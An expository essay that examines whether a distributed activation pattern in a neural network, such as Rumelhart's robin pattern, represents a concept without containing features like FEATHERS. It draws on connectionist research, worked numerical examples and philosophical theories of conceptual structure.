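# Whether a distributed activation pattern can represent a concept without containing the concept's features

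## Units, patterns and the two ways of coding a concept

An artificial neural network consists of many simple, connected computing elements. Programmers show it examples instead of writing facts into it one by one, and a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network gives the right responses. Since the 1980s, psychologists and philosophers in the movement called connectionism have used such networks to model how people store and use concepts. Current language models are far larger networks of the same general kind.

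The psychologist David Rumelhart built a small network that learned facts about plants and animals. When a user switches on the inputs "robin" and "has" in such a network, the output "feathers" correctly comes on. Yet the elements between input and output hold only a list of numbers, and none of these elements stands for feathers. On many theories of concepts, BIRD (capitals mark a concept, as opposed to a word or an animal) has simpler concepts such as FEATHERS and WINGS as parts. If the list of numbers represents robins, or birds, it appears to represent a concept without containing the concept's features. Whether it does depends on what "represent", "contain" and "part" mean, and on how the numbers come about.

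### How a network computes

Each element, or unit, is a rough stand-in for a neuron. At any moment it has one number, its activation, often between 0 and 1. Each connection also has a number, its weight. A positive weight tends to raise the receiving unit's activation and a negative weight tends to lower it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the usual rule, in which the influence of unit i on unit u is the activation of i times the weight between them, and u adds up the influences of all units that feed it. An activation function then converts this sum into u's own activation. A step function with a threshold of 0.65 converts a sum of 0.7 into 1 and a sum of 0.2 into 0. Many networks use a smooth S-shaped curve instead, so that a slightly larger sum gives a slightly larger activation.

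Units are arranged in layers. The modeller sets the input layer, reads off the output layer, and decides what the units in both stand for. One or more hidden layers lie between these two, and nobody assigns a meaning to their activations. Two fully connected layers of 100 units each have 10,000 weights between them, so even a modest network has too many weights to set by hand.

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described the procedure that made hidden layers trainable. The weights start at random values. The modeller presents an example, activity runs forward to the outputs, and the procedure compares each output with the desired one. It corrects each weight leading into an output unit in proportion to that unit's error times the sending unit's activation. A hidden unit has no desired value, so the procedure passes the output errors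 back along the weights, calculates how much the hidden unit contributed to them, and uses the result as that unit's error. Each correction is small, and training repeats the cycle many times over the whole set of examples. According to the paper, the hidden units "come to represent important features of the task domain". Researchers have disputed ever since how far this is true of single units and how far only of whole patterns.

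A pattern is the list of activations across a layer at one moment. These numbers are also the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis for each unit. In an invented example, a hidden layer has two units, and their activations are 0.2 and 0.7 for "robin", 0.3 and 0.6 for "sparrow", and 0.9 and 0.1 for "salmon". The robin point is about 0.14 from the sparrow point and about 0.92 from the salmon point. A layer of fifty units needs fifty dimensions, which nobody can draw, but distance is calculated in the same way.

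These distances are informative. Jeffrey Elman trained a network to predict the next word in simple sentences. In its hidden layer, the patterns for "boy", "cat", "ball" and "potato" were closer to one another than to the patterns for "runs" and "ate", and "boy" and "cat" were closer to each other than either was to "ball". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, networks that start from different random weights often divide up their hidden space in similar ways, even though their individual units and weights differ considerably. The arrangement of the points can therefore be more stable across networks than the behavior of any single unit.

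### One unit or many

A network can represent a set of things in two broad ways, and most later writers start from the definitions that Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart gave in *Distributed Representations* (1986). In a local representation, each unit stands for one thing, such as robins or gorillas. In a distributed representation, a pattern over many units stands for each thing, and each unit helps to represent many things. Both conditions are necessary, because ten units that came on only for robins would still be a local code, with nine of them redundant.

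Hinton and colleagues granted that local codes are easier to understand and to build. They preferred distributed patterns mainly because a network that uses them generalises without any added mechanism. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training changes the weights leading out of the units active for "chimpanzee". Many of the same units are active for "gorilla", so the network also becomes more likely to infer that gorillas like onions, much as a person would. With one unit per animal, changing the chimpanzee unit's weights does not affect the gorilla unit's, so the modeller has to add another process to produce the same generalisation.

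Patterns also make better use of a limited number of units. Hinton and colleagues showed this with the position of a dot in a plane. A local code cuts the plane into small separate zones and gives each zone a unit. With n units the grid is √n zones wide, so accuracy (the number of different codes the network runs through as the dot crosses the plane) grows only as the square root of n. In a space of k dimensions it grows as the kth root. The alternative is coarse coding, in which the zones are large and overlap. The dot now falls within many zones at once, and the code changes every time the dot crosses the edge of any of them. If the zones have radius r, accuracy is proportional to

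n × r^(k−1)

and so rises in step with the number of units. It also rises with the size of the zones. In a space of six dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 2^5, or 32. Each unit has become vaguer while the pattern as a whole has become more exact.

This gain comes with two limitations. If several dots are present at once, they must be at least about a zone's width apart, or their codes merge. Neighbouring dots also share most of their active units, so they tend to have similar effects on the rest of the network, which is useful only when the task requires similar effects.

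For concepts, a set of items takes the place of a zone. Hinton and colleagues considered a middle layer in which each unit comes on for a whole set of written words, one of which may be "cat". No unit picks out "cat" alone, but only "cat" belongs to all the sets whose units are active. Each active unit supports every element of meaning that occurs in any of its words, and an element comes on only if all the active units support it. A wrong element slips through with probability

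f = [1 − (1 − p)^(w−1)]^u

where p is the proportion of words that have the element in their meaning, w is the number of words in each set, and u is the number of active units. With p at one in a hundred and both w and u at ten, f is about two in a hundred billion. Units that are individually ambiguous can between them fix a meaning almost without error, provided that each element of meaning is fairly rare.

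They then trained a small network of this shape, with 30 letter units, 20 word-set units and 30 meaning units, on 20 words with randomly chosen meanings. After long training it produced the correct meaning 99.9 per cent of the time. When they removed a single word-set unit, errors usually rose slightly on several words. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced the exact meaning of another word. If the middle layer had held one unit per word, removing one unit would have wiped out one word and left the other 19 intact.

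### Why the grain of description matters

Whether a code is local or distributed depends on what it represents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a network whose input units stand for "has hooves", "swims" and "has fangs". The code is local for these properties because each has its own unit. The network represents a horse as a pattern over all the units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many animals, so the code is distributed for animals.

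In a code like this, the pattern for a concept clearly contains the concept's features, since each feature has its own unit. The pattern for a horse, for example, includes an active unit for hooves. Switching that unit off removes that feature from the pattern and leaves the others unchanged.

Hinton and colleagues described a design in which larger pieces of a pattern are transparent in the same way. To let a network learn that liking onions is specific to chimpanzees rather than common to all apes, they divided the units into two groups. Activations in the first group are the same for every ape, while those in the second differ between kinds of ape. The pattern for APE is then literally a separable part of the pattern for CHIMPANZEE.

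Training does not guarantee that a hidden layer will have either arrangement. Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained NETtalk in 1987 to pronounce English text, and it treats consonants and vowels differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* reports that analysis found no consonant unit or vowel unit in its hidden layer. Consonants instead produced one characteristic pattern across all the hidden units, and vowels produced another. In a case like this, the code is distributed for both the individual items and their properties, so no single unit can be identified as the feature. Such patterns make it hard to say whether a network's BIRD contains FEATHERS. The answer is easy for lists of features, but many arguments about "distributed representation" in general fail to distinguish the two cases.

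The philosopher Tim van Gelder thought that the usual definition missed the point in any case. It makes distribution a matter of spreading one item over many units. In his dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), he placed its essence in superposed storage, which he described as "multiple contents represented over the same space". What counts for him is that the same units, or the same weights, do the work of representing many things at once. (Writers in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online venue for research on the insides of trained networks, use "superposition" more narrowly, for the packing of more features into a layer than it has units.)

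Hinton and colleagues added random noise to every connection of the word-set units in their 20-word network, and accuracy fell from 99.3 to 64.3 per cent. When they retrained the network with a few of the words left out, it improved on those words too. The meanings were random, so the other words gave no clue to the missing ones. But every weight helped store every word, so retraining on some words removed noise from the weights that all of them used.

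Van Gelder allowed that superposed storage comes in degrees, since a network may use some units for every item and others for only a few. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* objects that a plain list of features would also count as superposed, because the unit for "has hooves" serves horses, cows and goats. The feature lists in older psychological models unrelated to neural networks would count too. The objection holds if the things represented are animals, but if they are properties, the hooves unit represents only one of them and nothing is superposed on it. Van Gelder's definition, like the one it was meant to replace, therefore requires care about whether the things represented are objects or their properties.

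### Prototypes and clusters

Psychologists had their own reasons to doubt that a concept is a fixed set of features. On the traditional view, having the concept of a bird means knowing a list of properties that all birds and only birds have. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested what people know about categories. They took 20 members of each of six categories, including furniture, fruit and vehicles, and asked 400 students to write down the attributes of items from these sets. In each of four categories, only one attribute was true of all 20 members, and in the other two, none was. Most attributes applied to only some members, a pattern Wittgenstein had called a family resemblance.

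Rosch and Mervis then scored each attribute by the number of members that had it, and gave each item the total of its attributes' scores. Items with higher totals tended to be those other people had rated as better examples of the category, with rank correlations from 0.84 to 0.94. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common and the five least typical had 2. The best examples make up what Rosch called the prototype of a category. The same reasoning covers birds. Pressbooks' *Nature of Categories*, an open textbook chapter, contrasts the robin, which is small, flies, sings and nests in trees, with the penguin.

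In another part of the study, fifteen people per category rated how similar each pair of items was, and a scaling program used the ratings to place similar items near each other in a space. The stronger an item's family resemblance, the closer it tended to be to the middle, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.95 for the five categories in this part of the study. We can therefore think of a prototype as the centre of a cloud of category members. We can think of the patterns in a trained hidden layer in a very similar way. If the patterns for robin, sparrow and canary lie close together, their average is a point in the middle of the cluster, and we can measure how far the pattern for penguin is from that point. The similarity is close enough that many writers have treated prototype theory and connectionism as mutually supportive.

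Rosch and Mervis derived their prototypes from lists of attributes, and anyone can find "has feathers" on the list for BIRD. The centre of a cluster in a hidden layer is a list of activations, with no entry for feathers. Rosch and Mervis did not claim that people store lists of attributes. They said that their work was not a model of how people learn or process categories, and they allowed that discrete attributes like those they had collected "may be an analytic myth". Their ratings could equally come from a mind that stores a weighted list of features for each category or from one that stores only positions in a space.

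## A network that learns that robins have feathers

Rumelhart described his network in 1990, and again with Peter Todd in 1993. He wanted to show that a trained network could hold the same facts as an older computer model, Ross Quillian's hierarchical network. In Quillian's model, every concept is a node in a tree. CANARY has a link up to BIRD, and BIRD has a link up to ANIMAL. The model stores the fact that birds have feathers in one obvious place, a labelled link from BIRD. To find out whether a canary has feathers, a program starts at CANARY and climbs the tree until it reaches that link. Rumelhart's network used the same facts but had no such links.

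The psychologists Timothy Rogers and James McClelland later made the network the centre of a theory of how people store general knowledge about objects. *Semantic Cognition* (2003) describes their version in enough detail for a reader to follow a single fact through it.

### The layers and the training set

The input side has two groups of units. The Item group has eight, one each for pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon. The Relation group has four, for "ISA" (short for "is a"), "is", "can" and "has". The modeller switches on one unit in each group, and the pair works like an incomplete sentence, such as "robin has".

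The item units connect to a hidden layer of eight units, which Rogers and McClelland call the Representation layer. This layer and the relation units connect to a second, larger hidden layer, which connects to 36 output units. Fifteen of the outputs are names, such as "robin", "bird" and "animal". Six complete a sentence with "is", five complete one with "can", and ten, including "feathers", complete one with "has".

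Both ends of the network therefore use a local code. The robin input is no more like the canary input than the oak input, so any similarity in how the network represents robins and canaries has to come from training. Rogers and McClelland think that real semantic memory uses distributed codes throughout. They gave each item and property a single unit mainly because this makes the network easier to analyse.

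Eight items and four relations make 32 training cases. Each case has a target of 1 for every output that truly completes the sentence and 0 for every other output. For "robin has", the targets for "skin", "wings" and "feathers" are 1 and the remaining 33 are 0. Even "bird" and "fly" have a target of 0, because they do not complete a sentence with "has". In each epoch, or pass through the set, the network received all 32 cases in random order, and the training program adjusted the weights slightly after each one. After about 3,500 epochs, every output was within 0.1 of its target in every case.

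### Following "robin has"

Suppose that after training, the modeller sets "robin" and "has" to 1. All the other item units are at 0, so the only input each Representation unit gets from the Item group is its weight from the robin unit. The unit turns its total input x into an activation using the S-shaped logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The network's pattern for robins is therefore little more than a copy of the eight weights that lead out of the robin unit. The pattern is the same for "robin has" and "robin can" because the relation units do not connect to this layer.

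The second hidden layer combines the item with the relation, since each of its units receives input from all eight Representation units and from the "has" unit. The resulting patterns can differ greatly from one relation to another, as Rogers and McClelland (2000) showed in *Are theories necessary to constrain concepts?* with a larger version of the network that had 21 items. With "can" switched on, all the plants had practically the same pattern in the second hidden layer, because all any of them can do is grow. With "is" switched on, the same plants had clearly different patterns. An oak and a rose can therefore have distinct patterns in the Representation layer but nearly identical ones in the second hidden layer.

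The "feathers" unit takes a weighted sum of the second hidden layer's activations and adds a bias, a constant that does not depend on the input. Rogers and McClelland set the bias of every output unit to −2. With no other input, "feathers" would have an activation of about 0.12. To come within 0.1 of a target of 1, its total must reach about 2.2, so the hidden layer must supply at least 4.2. To come within 0.1 of a target of 0, its total must be −2.2 or lower. The training set requires the high total for only two of the 32 cases, "robin has" and "canary has".

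"Robin can" is one of the cases that require the low total. The robin pattern in the Representation layer is the same for "robin can" and "robin has", so this pattern alone does not switch "feathers" on. It does so only together with the "has" unit and the weights of the two later stages.

### How the patterns come apart

To see how the patterns arise, Rogers and McClelland stopped training at several points and recorded the eight Representation activations for each item. At epoch 50 all the items had nearly the same pattern, with activations close to 0.5. By epoch 100 the plants had separated from the animals, but finer groups had not yet formed. The pattern for "oak", for example, was still closer to "rose" than to "pine". By epoch 150 birds had separated from fish and trees from flowers, and every item had its own pattern. A clustering program that used only the distances between the patterns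 produced Quillian's tree, although nobody had built a tree into the network.

The network learns the broad division first because of how the corrections add up. At the start, all the animals have almost the same pattern, so a change to the later weights that helps switch on "skin" for the robin also helps for the salmon, and these changes accumulate. "Feathers" is right for the robin and canary but wrong for the salmon and sunfish. While the four share a pattern, a correction for a bird also raises the "feathers" output for the fish, and the next correction for a fish reverses it.

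The way errors travel back through the network also reinforces this order. Output errors reach the Representation layer only through the weights in between, and they have little influence until those weights start to become useful. Rogers and McClelland tracked the error signals for the canary and found that, for a period, outputs that distinguish animals from plants, such as "move", changed the canary's pattern much more than outputs such as "fly" or "sing". Properties that distinguish birds from fish, such as "feathers", gain influence later, which is when the patterns for birds and fish move apart.

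Another of their simulations shows that two inputs end up with nearly identical patterns unless the network has to produce different outputs for them. They added five cats and five dogs to the 21-item network, each with its own input unit. The cats all had the same properties. Most of the dogs differed from one another in at least one property, but two of them, Lassie and Laddie, had identical properties. After training, the five cats had nearly identical patterns, as did Lassie and Laddie, while the other dogs' patterns were similar but distinguishable.

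Feathers are therefore among the causes of the robin pattern. If the training set had given feathers to the salmon instead of the robin, both patterns would have been different. But a pattern need not contain its causes, and Rogers and McClelland deny that the properties are parts of the pattern.

### Units without content of their own

*Semantic Cognition* states that the learned patterns "are not lists of semantic features". No unit in the Representation layer marks the presence or absence of a property that a person would name. The patterns capture how similar the items are to one another, and a pattern produces a particular property only in combination with the rest of the network. *Précis of Semantic Cognition* (Rogers and McClelland, 2007), a summary written for the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, says more strongly that the hidden units "have no explicit content in themselves",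 and that nobody can find out what the network "knows" just by looking at their activations. One has to give it an input and see which outputs come on.

Rumelhart's sparrow experiment illustrates how much such patterns can still do. The network had been trained without a sparrow among its items. Rumelhart gave it the single fact that a sparrow is a bird by adjusting activations and leaving the weights unchanged. The Representation units start from a neutral pattern, with the "ISA" unit on. The procedure compares the "bird" output with 1, ignores all other outputs, and passes the error back to the Representation units. It then shifts their activations slightly to reduce the error, and repeats these steps until the error stops changing. The resulting pattern is the network's pattern for "sparrow".

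Rumelhart then combined this pattern with each of the four relations. The network strongly activated everything the robin and canary have in common, including "wings", "feathers" and "fly". It partly activated "red" and "sing", each of which is true of only one of the two. This happened because the new pattern was close to the patterns for robin and canary, and similar patterns have similar effects on the later layers. No training case had included a sparrow's feathers, and the network did not look up a list of what birds have. Rogers and McClelland compare this with how a person knows that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. Mortality is "implicit" in how the person represents Socrates, so the person need not first recall that he is a man and that all men are mortal.

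This experiment supports the claim that a pattern can lead to "feathers" without a separate element for feathers, but it does not show that the pattern does so by itself. The procedure found the sparrow pattern by searching for activations that would make the existing weights switch on "bird", so the weights determined both the pattern and what it led to.

The denial that hidden units have content also goes somewhat further than the evidence. By epoch 100 the plants had one kind of pattern and the animals another. Two groups of patterns can differ only if some units have different activations in them, and one of these units might well be high for every animal and low for every plant. Nothing in the training procedure requires such a unit, and nothing prevents one. (In Hinton's family-tree network, from which Rumelhart's descends, the question of what single units stand for has a history of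 its own.)

In *Reading Semantic Cognition as a theory of concepts*, a response published alongside the summary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Snedeker (2008) pointed out that the network's concepts could be either its input and output units or its hidden patterns. If they are the input and output units, the network has the same concepts throughout training and only learns facts that connect them. If they are the hidden patterns, the concepts themselves change during training.

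If the concepts are the input and output units, then ROBIN and FEATHERS are two separate units, and training teaches the network to produce the second from the first. Neither contains the other. If the concepts are hidden patterns, then ROBIN is a pattern, but the network has no corresponding pattern for FEATHERS, because feathers never appear as an item. BIRD has no hidden pattern either, because "bird" is only an output name. The nearest thing to one is the region around the patterns for robin and canary.

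In the *Précis*, Rogers and McClelland treat the inputs and target outputs as standing for what a person perceives, and they assign the "conceptual" representations to the two hidden layers. So on their view, the concept of a robin is a hidden pattern, and "feathers" names something the network predicts from it.

### A worked example

A small invented case makes it possible to check the claim about looking at activations. Suppose that the last hidden layer of a trained network has three units, and that with "has" switched on, five items produce the activations listed below. The "feathers" output has weights of 2, −10 and 10 from the three units and a bias of −4. For the robin, its total is

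2 × 0.9 − 10 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.7 − 4 = 2.8

and the logistic function turns 2.8 into 0.94.

| Item | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total | "Feathers" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 0.94 |
| canary | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.93 |
| dog | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −3.2 | 0.04 |
| oak | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −4.6 | 0.01 |
| salmon | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −8.6 | 0.00 |

The output is correct for all five items, but none of the three hidden units is a feathers unit. Units 1 and 2 each have the same activation for the dog as for the robin, and unit 3 has the same activation for the oak as for the canary. No threshold on any single unit can therefore separate the birds from the other items.

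Together, the three weighted units do separate the birds from the rest. The weights (2, −10, 10), one for each unit, also define a direction in the three-dimensional space of patterns. How far a pattern lies in this direction is measured by multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results, without the bias. The total is 6.8 for the robin, 6.6 for the canary, 0.8 for the dog, −0.6 for the oak and −4.6 for the salmon. The bias of −4 puts the dividing line at 4, between the birds and the rest. Roughly, the output is high when unit 3 is much more active than unit 2, which in this example happens only for birds.

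Other outputs can use the same three units differently. An "animal" output with a weight of 10 from unit 1, no weight from the other two and a bias of −5 gives 0.98 for the robin and the dog, 0.95 for the canary, 0.88 for the salmon and 0.05 for the oak. Unit 1 distinguishes animals by itself and also contributes slightly to "feathers", so the layer's representation is local for "animal" and distributed for "feathers".

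Rogers and McClelland are therefore right that an observer cannot work out the network's answer from the activations alone, which here are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7. But an observer who also has the output weights can do the sum for feathers on paper, without running the network. Querying the network is a convenient way to do this sum, and by far the easiest in a network with several layers.

### Available in the last hidden layer, but not necessarily earlier

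The separation in the example follows from how the output unit works. The unit only passes a weighted sum of the layer before it through a curve that always rises. If "feathers" is above 0.5 for every bird and below 0.5 for everything else, the weighted sums for the birds must all lie above a certain value and the other sums must all lie below it. The weights therefore define a direction that separates birds from everything else. Whenever a network's final output unit gets a property right, the property must be available along a direction in the layer just before it, even if no single unit in that layer has anything to do with the property.

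The same argument does not extend to earlier layers, because further curves and sums come between them and the output. Suppose that an earlier layer has two units, with activations of (1, 1) for the robin, (0, 0) for the canary, (1, 0) for the salmon and (0, 1) for the oak. No weighted sum of these two units can put both birds above a threshold and the other two items below it. If the weights are a and b, the sums are a + b for the robin, 0 for the canary, a for the salmon and b for the oak. The two birds' sums therefore have the same total as the other two, a + b, but two numbers above a threshold must have a larger total than two numbers below it.

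A network can still get the answer right if it has one more hidden layer. One unit in that layer can come on when both earlier units are active, and another when neither is. The "feathers" unit can then come on when either of these two does. The earlier layer had a different pattern for each of the four items, but feathers corresponded to a direction only after a later layer had rearranged the patterns.

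In Rumelhart's network, the second hidden layer is thus the one that must have a direction for feathers. The Representation layer, which Rogers and McClelland analysed most closely, need not have one. It probably does have a direction that separates the birds, because a flat boundary can nearly always divide eight patterns in eight dimensions into any two groups, including arbitrary ones such as robin, oak and salmon against the rest. With so few items, finding a direction for birds in that layer would be very weak evidence about how the network works.

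Moving to a later layer can also destroy a direction. Under "can", the plants had almost the same pattern in the second hidden layer, which kept very little of what separated the oak from the rose in the Representation layer. No output could have used that second layer to add that the rose has petals. Whether a property is available depends on the layer and, in this network, on which relation is switched on.

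### The same pattern with a different readout

If every weight into the "feathers" unit and the unit's bias change sign in the three-unit example, the weights become −2, 10 and −10 and the bias becomes 4. The robin's hidden activations stay at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, but its total changes from 2.8 to −2.8, and "feathers" falls from 0.94 to 0.06. The canary now gets 0.07, the dog 0.96, the oak 0.99 and the salmon almost exactly 1. The same hidden patterns now activate "feathers" strongly for everything except the birds.

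A pattern therefore carries "feathers" only relative to a readout, a computation that takes the pattern and yields the property. Someone might object that the reversed weights are artificial, since training would never produce them. The weights into "feathers" and the patterns in the hidden layers developed in response to each other, so the robin pattern does have a definite effect in this network. The objection is fair, but anyone who makes it is appealing to the weights, and so accepts that the pattern has this effect only as part of that network.

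Rogers and McClelland's own simulations include a less contrived case. To see how the network would extend a new fact, they added an output unit for a made-up property, "queem", to the 21-item version. They froze all the existing weights and trained only the weights into the new unit, until the input "maple is" activated it. The hidden patterns did not change, so the maple's pattern came to activate "queem" solely through the change in the readout.

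Rogers and McClelland found that when they taught the network a new property of one item after 500 epochs of ordinary training, it extended the property to everything in the same broad category. When they taught it later in training, the network extended the property to different groups of items, depending on whether the property went with "is", "can" or "has". Nobody chose these groups when adding the unit, and the new weights had learned from a single item. The existing patterns determined which other items would share the property, because a readout can't easily treat items with similar patterns differently. What the network outputs for those items still depends on the readout.

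Even the trained weights do not fully single out feathers. In the eight-item set, the robin and the canary are the only items with feathers and the only items with wings, so the two outputs have identical targets in all 32 cases. The targets are also identical in the 21-item set, where four birds have both properties and no other item has either. Swapping the labels on the two output units after training would therefore be undetectable from the training cases.

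### How properties share a few learned dimensions

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2019), Andrew Saxe, McClelland and Surya Ganguli gave a mathematical account of what the network learns if it gives feathers no element of their own. They simplified the network until they could solve the equations for its learning exactly. Their version has one input unit for each item, one hidden layer and one output for each property. It has no relation units, and its units are linear, so each passes on its weighted sum without an S-shaped curve.

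The facts that such a network has to learn form a table, with a row for each property and a column for each item. A standard method, singular value decomposition, breaks any such table into a sum of simpler ones. Each simpler table corresponds to one dimension and is built from a position for each item along the dimension, a number for how strongly each property goes with the dimension, and an overall strength, s. In a table with a tree structure like Quillian's, one dimension separates animals from plants, another separates birds from fish, and others correspond to finer distinctions.

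Saxe and colleagues proved that if the initial weights are small, the network learns each dimension separately. The amount of it that the network has acquired by time t is

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where a₀ is the small amount present at the start and τ is a constant that sets the speed of learning. The formula describes an S-shaped rise from a₀ to s. For a long time almost nothing happens, and then the dimension appears fairly suddenly. The waiting time is roughly proportional to 1/s, so strong dimensions come first. Contrasts that involve many items and many properties are the strong ones, which is why animals separate from plants before birds separate from fish. A linear network without a hidden layer learns all its dimensions at the same rate, so the successive waves come from having the extra layer.

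We can work this out for feathers using a simplified version of Rumelhart's eight items, in which every branch of the tree divides evenly and no property cuts across the branches. (In the real set, colours do, since the rose, the robin and the salmon are all red.) The row for feathers is then the sum of three parts. Every item receives ¼. The contrast between animals and plants adds ¼ for each animal and subtracts ¼ for each plant. The contrast between birds and fish adds ½ for each bird and subtracts ½ for each fish. As the network learns the three parts in turn, its "feathers" output changes as follows.

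| Items | Part common to all items | With animals against plants | With birds against fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin, canary | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| salmon, sunfish | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| pine, oak, rose, daisy | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

For a while, the network half-activates "feathers" for the salmon, because it has learned that the salmon is an animal but not yet that it isn't a bird. Rogers and McClelland had seen a similar mistake in their 21-item network. At epoch 1,500, after 150 training cases in which the pine had no leaves, the network still strongly activated "leaves" for the pine, since most other plants have them. It corrected the mistake only when the pine's pattern had moved away from those of the other plants.

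None of the three parts is specific to feathers. "Wings" combines the same parts in the same amounts, and "gills" differs only in that the contrast between birds and fish has the opposite sign. "Move" uses the contrast between animals and plants but not the one between birds and fish. The network therefore needs far fewer dimensions than it has properties, and each property is a particular mixture of those dimensions. The hidden layer contains the information that separates the birds from the other items, but as a combination of contrasts that many other properties also use.

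The solution also explains why single units lack meaning. It determines where the items lie relative to one another in the hidden layer, but not how the whole arrangement is rotated relative to the units. The random initial weights determine the rotation, so a unit may line up with the contrast between birds and fish in one trained network and contribute to every contrast in another. Saxe and colleagues proved this only for linear networks. Rumelhart's network applies an S-shaped curve to each unit separately, which treats some directions differently from others and so may give single units a meaning that the linear theory cannot predict.

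## What counts as a constituent of a concept

The robin pattern has no element for feathers, which is puzzling only if the concept of a robin, or of a bird, should have one. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether it should, partly because they mean different things when they call one concept a part of another.

### Containing a concept or leading to it

Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, distinguished two models of conceptual structure that earlier writers had mostly left unstated. On one of these, the containment model, a complex concept has other concepts as parts, as a sentence has words. Just as saying "Tony dropped the accordion" requires saying "accordion", thinking DROPPED THE ACCORDION requires ACCORDION to occur in the thought. So if BIRD contains FEATHERS, FEATHERS occurs in every thought in which BIRD occurs.

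On the inferential model, a concept only has to stand in a privileged relation, usually a disposition to infer, to the other concepts in its structure. Someone who thinks that a thing is red is disposed to conclude that it is colored, but can think RED without thinking COLOR. Similarly, BIRD has FEATHERS in its structure if people who think that something is a bird are disposed to conclude that it has feathers.

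Rumelhart's trained network has a disposition of this kind, since the robin pattern leads to "feathers" only when the "has" unit is on. If the inferential model is right, the network's concept of a robin has the structure it should have, with no element missing.

The inferential model is difficult to apply because it is unclear what counts as "privileged". Most people would agree that birds are smarter than rocks, but nobody supposes that SMARTER THAN A ROCK is part of BIRD. Laurence and Margolis found it hard to say in general how this differs from FLIES. They offered a suggestion they admitted was sketchy, that a concept's structure should be robust and theoretically significant, for example because nearly everyone has it. Rumelhart's network does not help to make this distinction. It computes "feathers", "skin" and "red" from "robin" by the same kind of weighted sum, and its weights do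 not separate parts of the concept from mere facts about robins.

### Definitions, prototypes and theories

On the classical theory, most concepts are definitions. BACHELOR consists of UNMARRIED and MAN, and applies to exactly the things that both parts apply to. People learn a concept by putting its parts together, and they categorise a thing by checking the parts one at a time. This fits naturally with containment, and Kant described such a predicate as "covertly" contained in the concept. Containment also gives a clear boundary, since FRIEND is not part of BACHELOR even though someone may always think of bachelors as good friends.

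Classical theorists can adopt the inferential model instead, and an experiment by Walter Kintsch, which Laurence and Margolis describe, gives them a reason to. On the standard analysis, CONVINCE means CAUSE TO BELIEVE and so has BELIEVE as a part. Kintsch had people listen to sentences for their meaning and signal as soon as they heard a particular speech sound. An earlier study had shown that people react more slowly when the sound follows a rare word, presumably because rare words take more effort. If extra parts also take extra effort, people should react more slowly after "convinced" than after "believed", but Kintsch found no difference.

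This result is unsurprising on the inferential model, which allows a person to think CONVINCE without thinking BELIEVE. But it counts against containment only if the mind has to unpack the parts of a concept one after another. Laurence and Margolis point out that the mind might handle a whole definition as a single chunk. Similarly, a layer of a network computes all its units in one step, so a pattern with ten meaningful parts need not take longer to produce than a pattern with two.

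The larger problem for the classical theory is that few definitions work. Even the definition of BACHELOR as an unmarried man is doubtful. Margolis and Laurence (2003) point out in their later survey, *Concepts*, that the Pope is an unmarried man, yet few people would call him a bachelor. UNMARRIED does at least seem necessary, since a bachelor who marries stops being one. But a chicken that has lost all its feathers is still a bird, so FEATHERS cannot belong to a definition that lists only what every bird must have. A classical theorist could substitute BELONGS TO A KIND THAT NORMALLY GROWS FEATHERS, which is true of the plucked chicken, but this condition is more complicated than the feature FEATHERS. The classical theory therefore gives little support to the idea that BIRD has FEATHERS as a constituent, although it is the theory on which concepts most obviously have constituents.

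Penguins are birds but cannot fly, so FLIES cannot be part of the definition of BIRD. They do have feathers, so they are not a counterexample to FEATHERS.

Prototype theorists can keep both features, because on their theory a thing falls under a concept if it has enough of the features, and no single feature is necessary. A common measure of similarity, which the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed, compares the feature set I of one item with the feature set J of another:

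Sim(I, J) = a·f(I ∩ J) − b·f(I − J) − c·f(J − I)

The first term counts the features the two sets share, and the other two subtract the features that only one set has. The function f can give some features more weight than others, and a, b and c set the importance of each term. In Laurence and Margolis's illustration, all the weights are 1, and BIRD has six features: flies, sings, lays eggs, is small, nests in trees and eats insects. A robin has all six and scores 6. A chicken has only one in their table and scores 1 − 5 = −4.

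We can test the penguin and the plucked chicken by adding feathers, wings and a beak to this list, which makes nine features. The penguin has four of them and scores 4 − 5 = −1. The plucked chicken has three and scores 3 − 6 = −3. A cow has none and scores −9, even before we subtract points for any features that only cows have. If the threshold for being a bird is −5, the penguin and the plucked chicken count as birds and the cow does not. FEATHERS can therefore be part of BIRD even though some birds have no feathers.

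This calculation treats a prototype as a list, in which FEATHERS must be a separate entry to add to the score or subtract from it. A prototype that is the centre of a cluster of activation patterns has no such entry, and Rosch's findings fit both versions. Prototype theory therefore supports the idea that BIRD contains FEATHERS only if we also assume that the mind stores prototypes as lists.

A third group of psychologists compare concepts to the terms of a scientific theory. On this view, known as the theory-theory, a concept's identity depends on its role in a body of explanatory beliefs. People may believe, for example, that an animal's insides or parentage make it a bird and also cause it to grow feathers. Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman found signs of such beliefs in four- and five-year-olds. When they asked whether a dog, for example, would still be a dog without its blood and bones,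 72 per cent of the answers were no. When they asked whether it would still be the same thing without its outside, such as its fur, 65 per cent were yes, which suggests that children who reason this way would still count a plucked chicken as a bird.

Laurence and Margolis explain why the theory-theory is incompatible with containment. Concepts in the same theory help to determine one another. For example, people believe that birds have feathers and that feathers grow on birds. If these beliefs made each concept a literal part of the other, BIRD would contain FEATHER and FEATHER would contain BIRD, which is as impossible as two boxes each being inside the other. Theory-theorists therefore have to use the inferential model, in which each concept can lead to the other.

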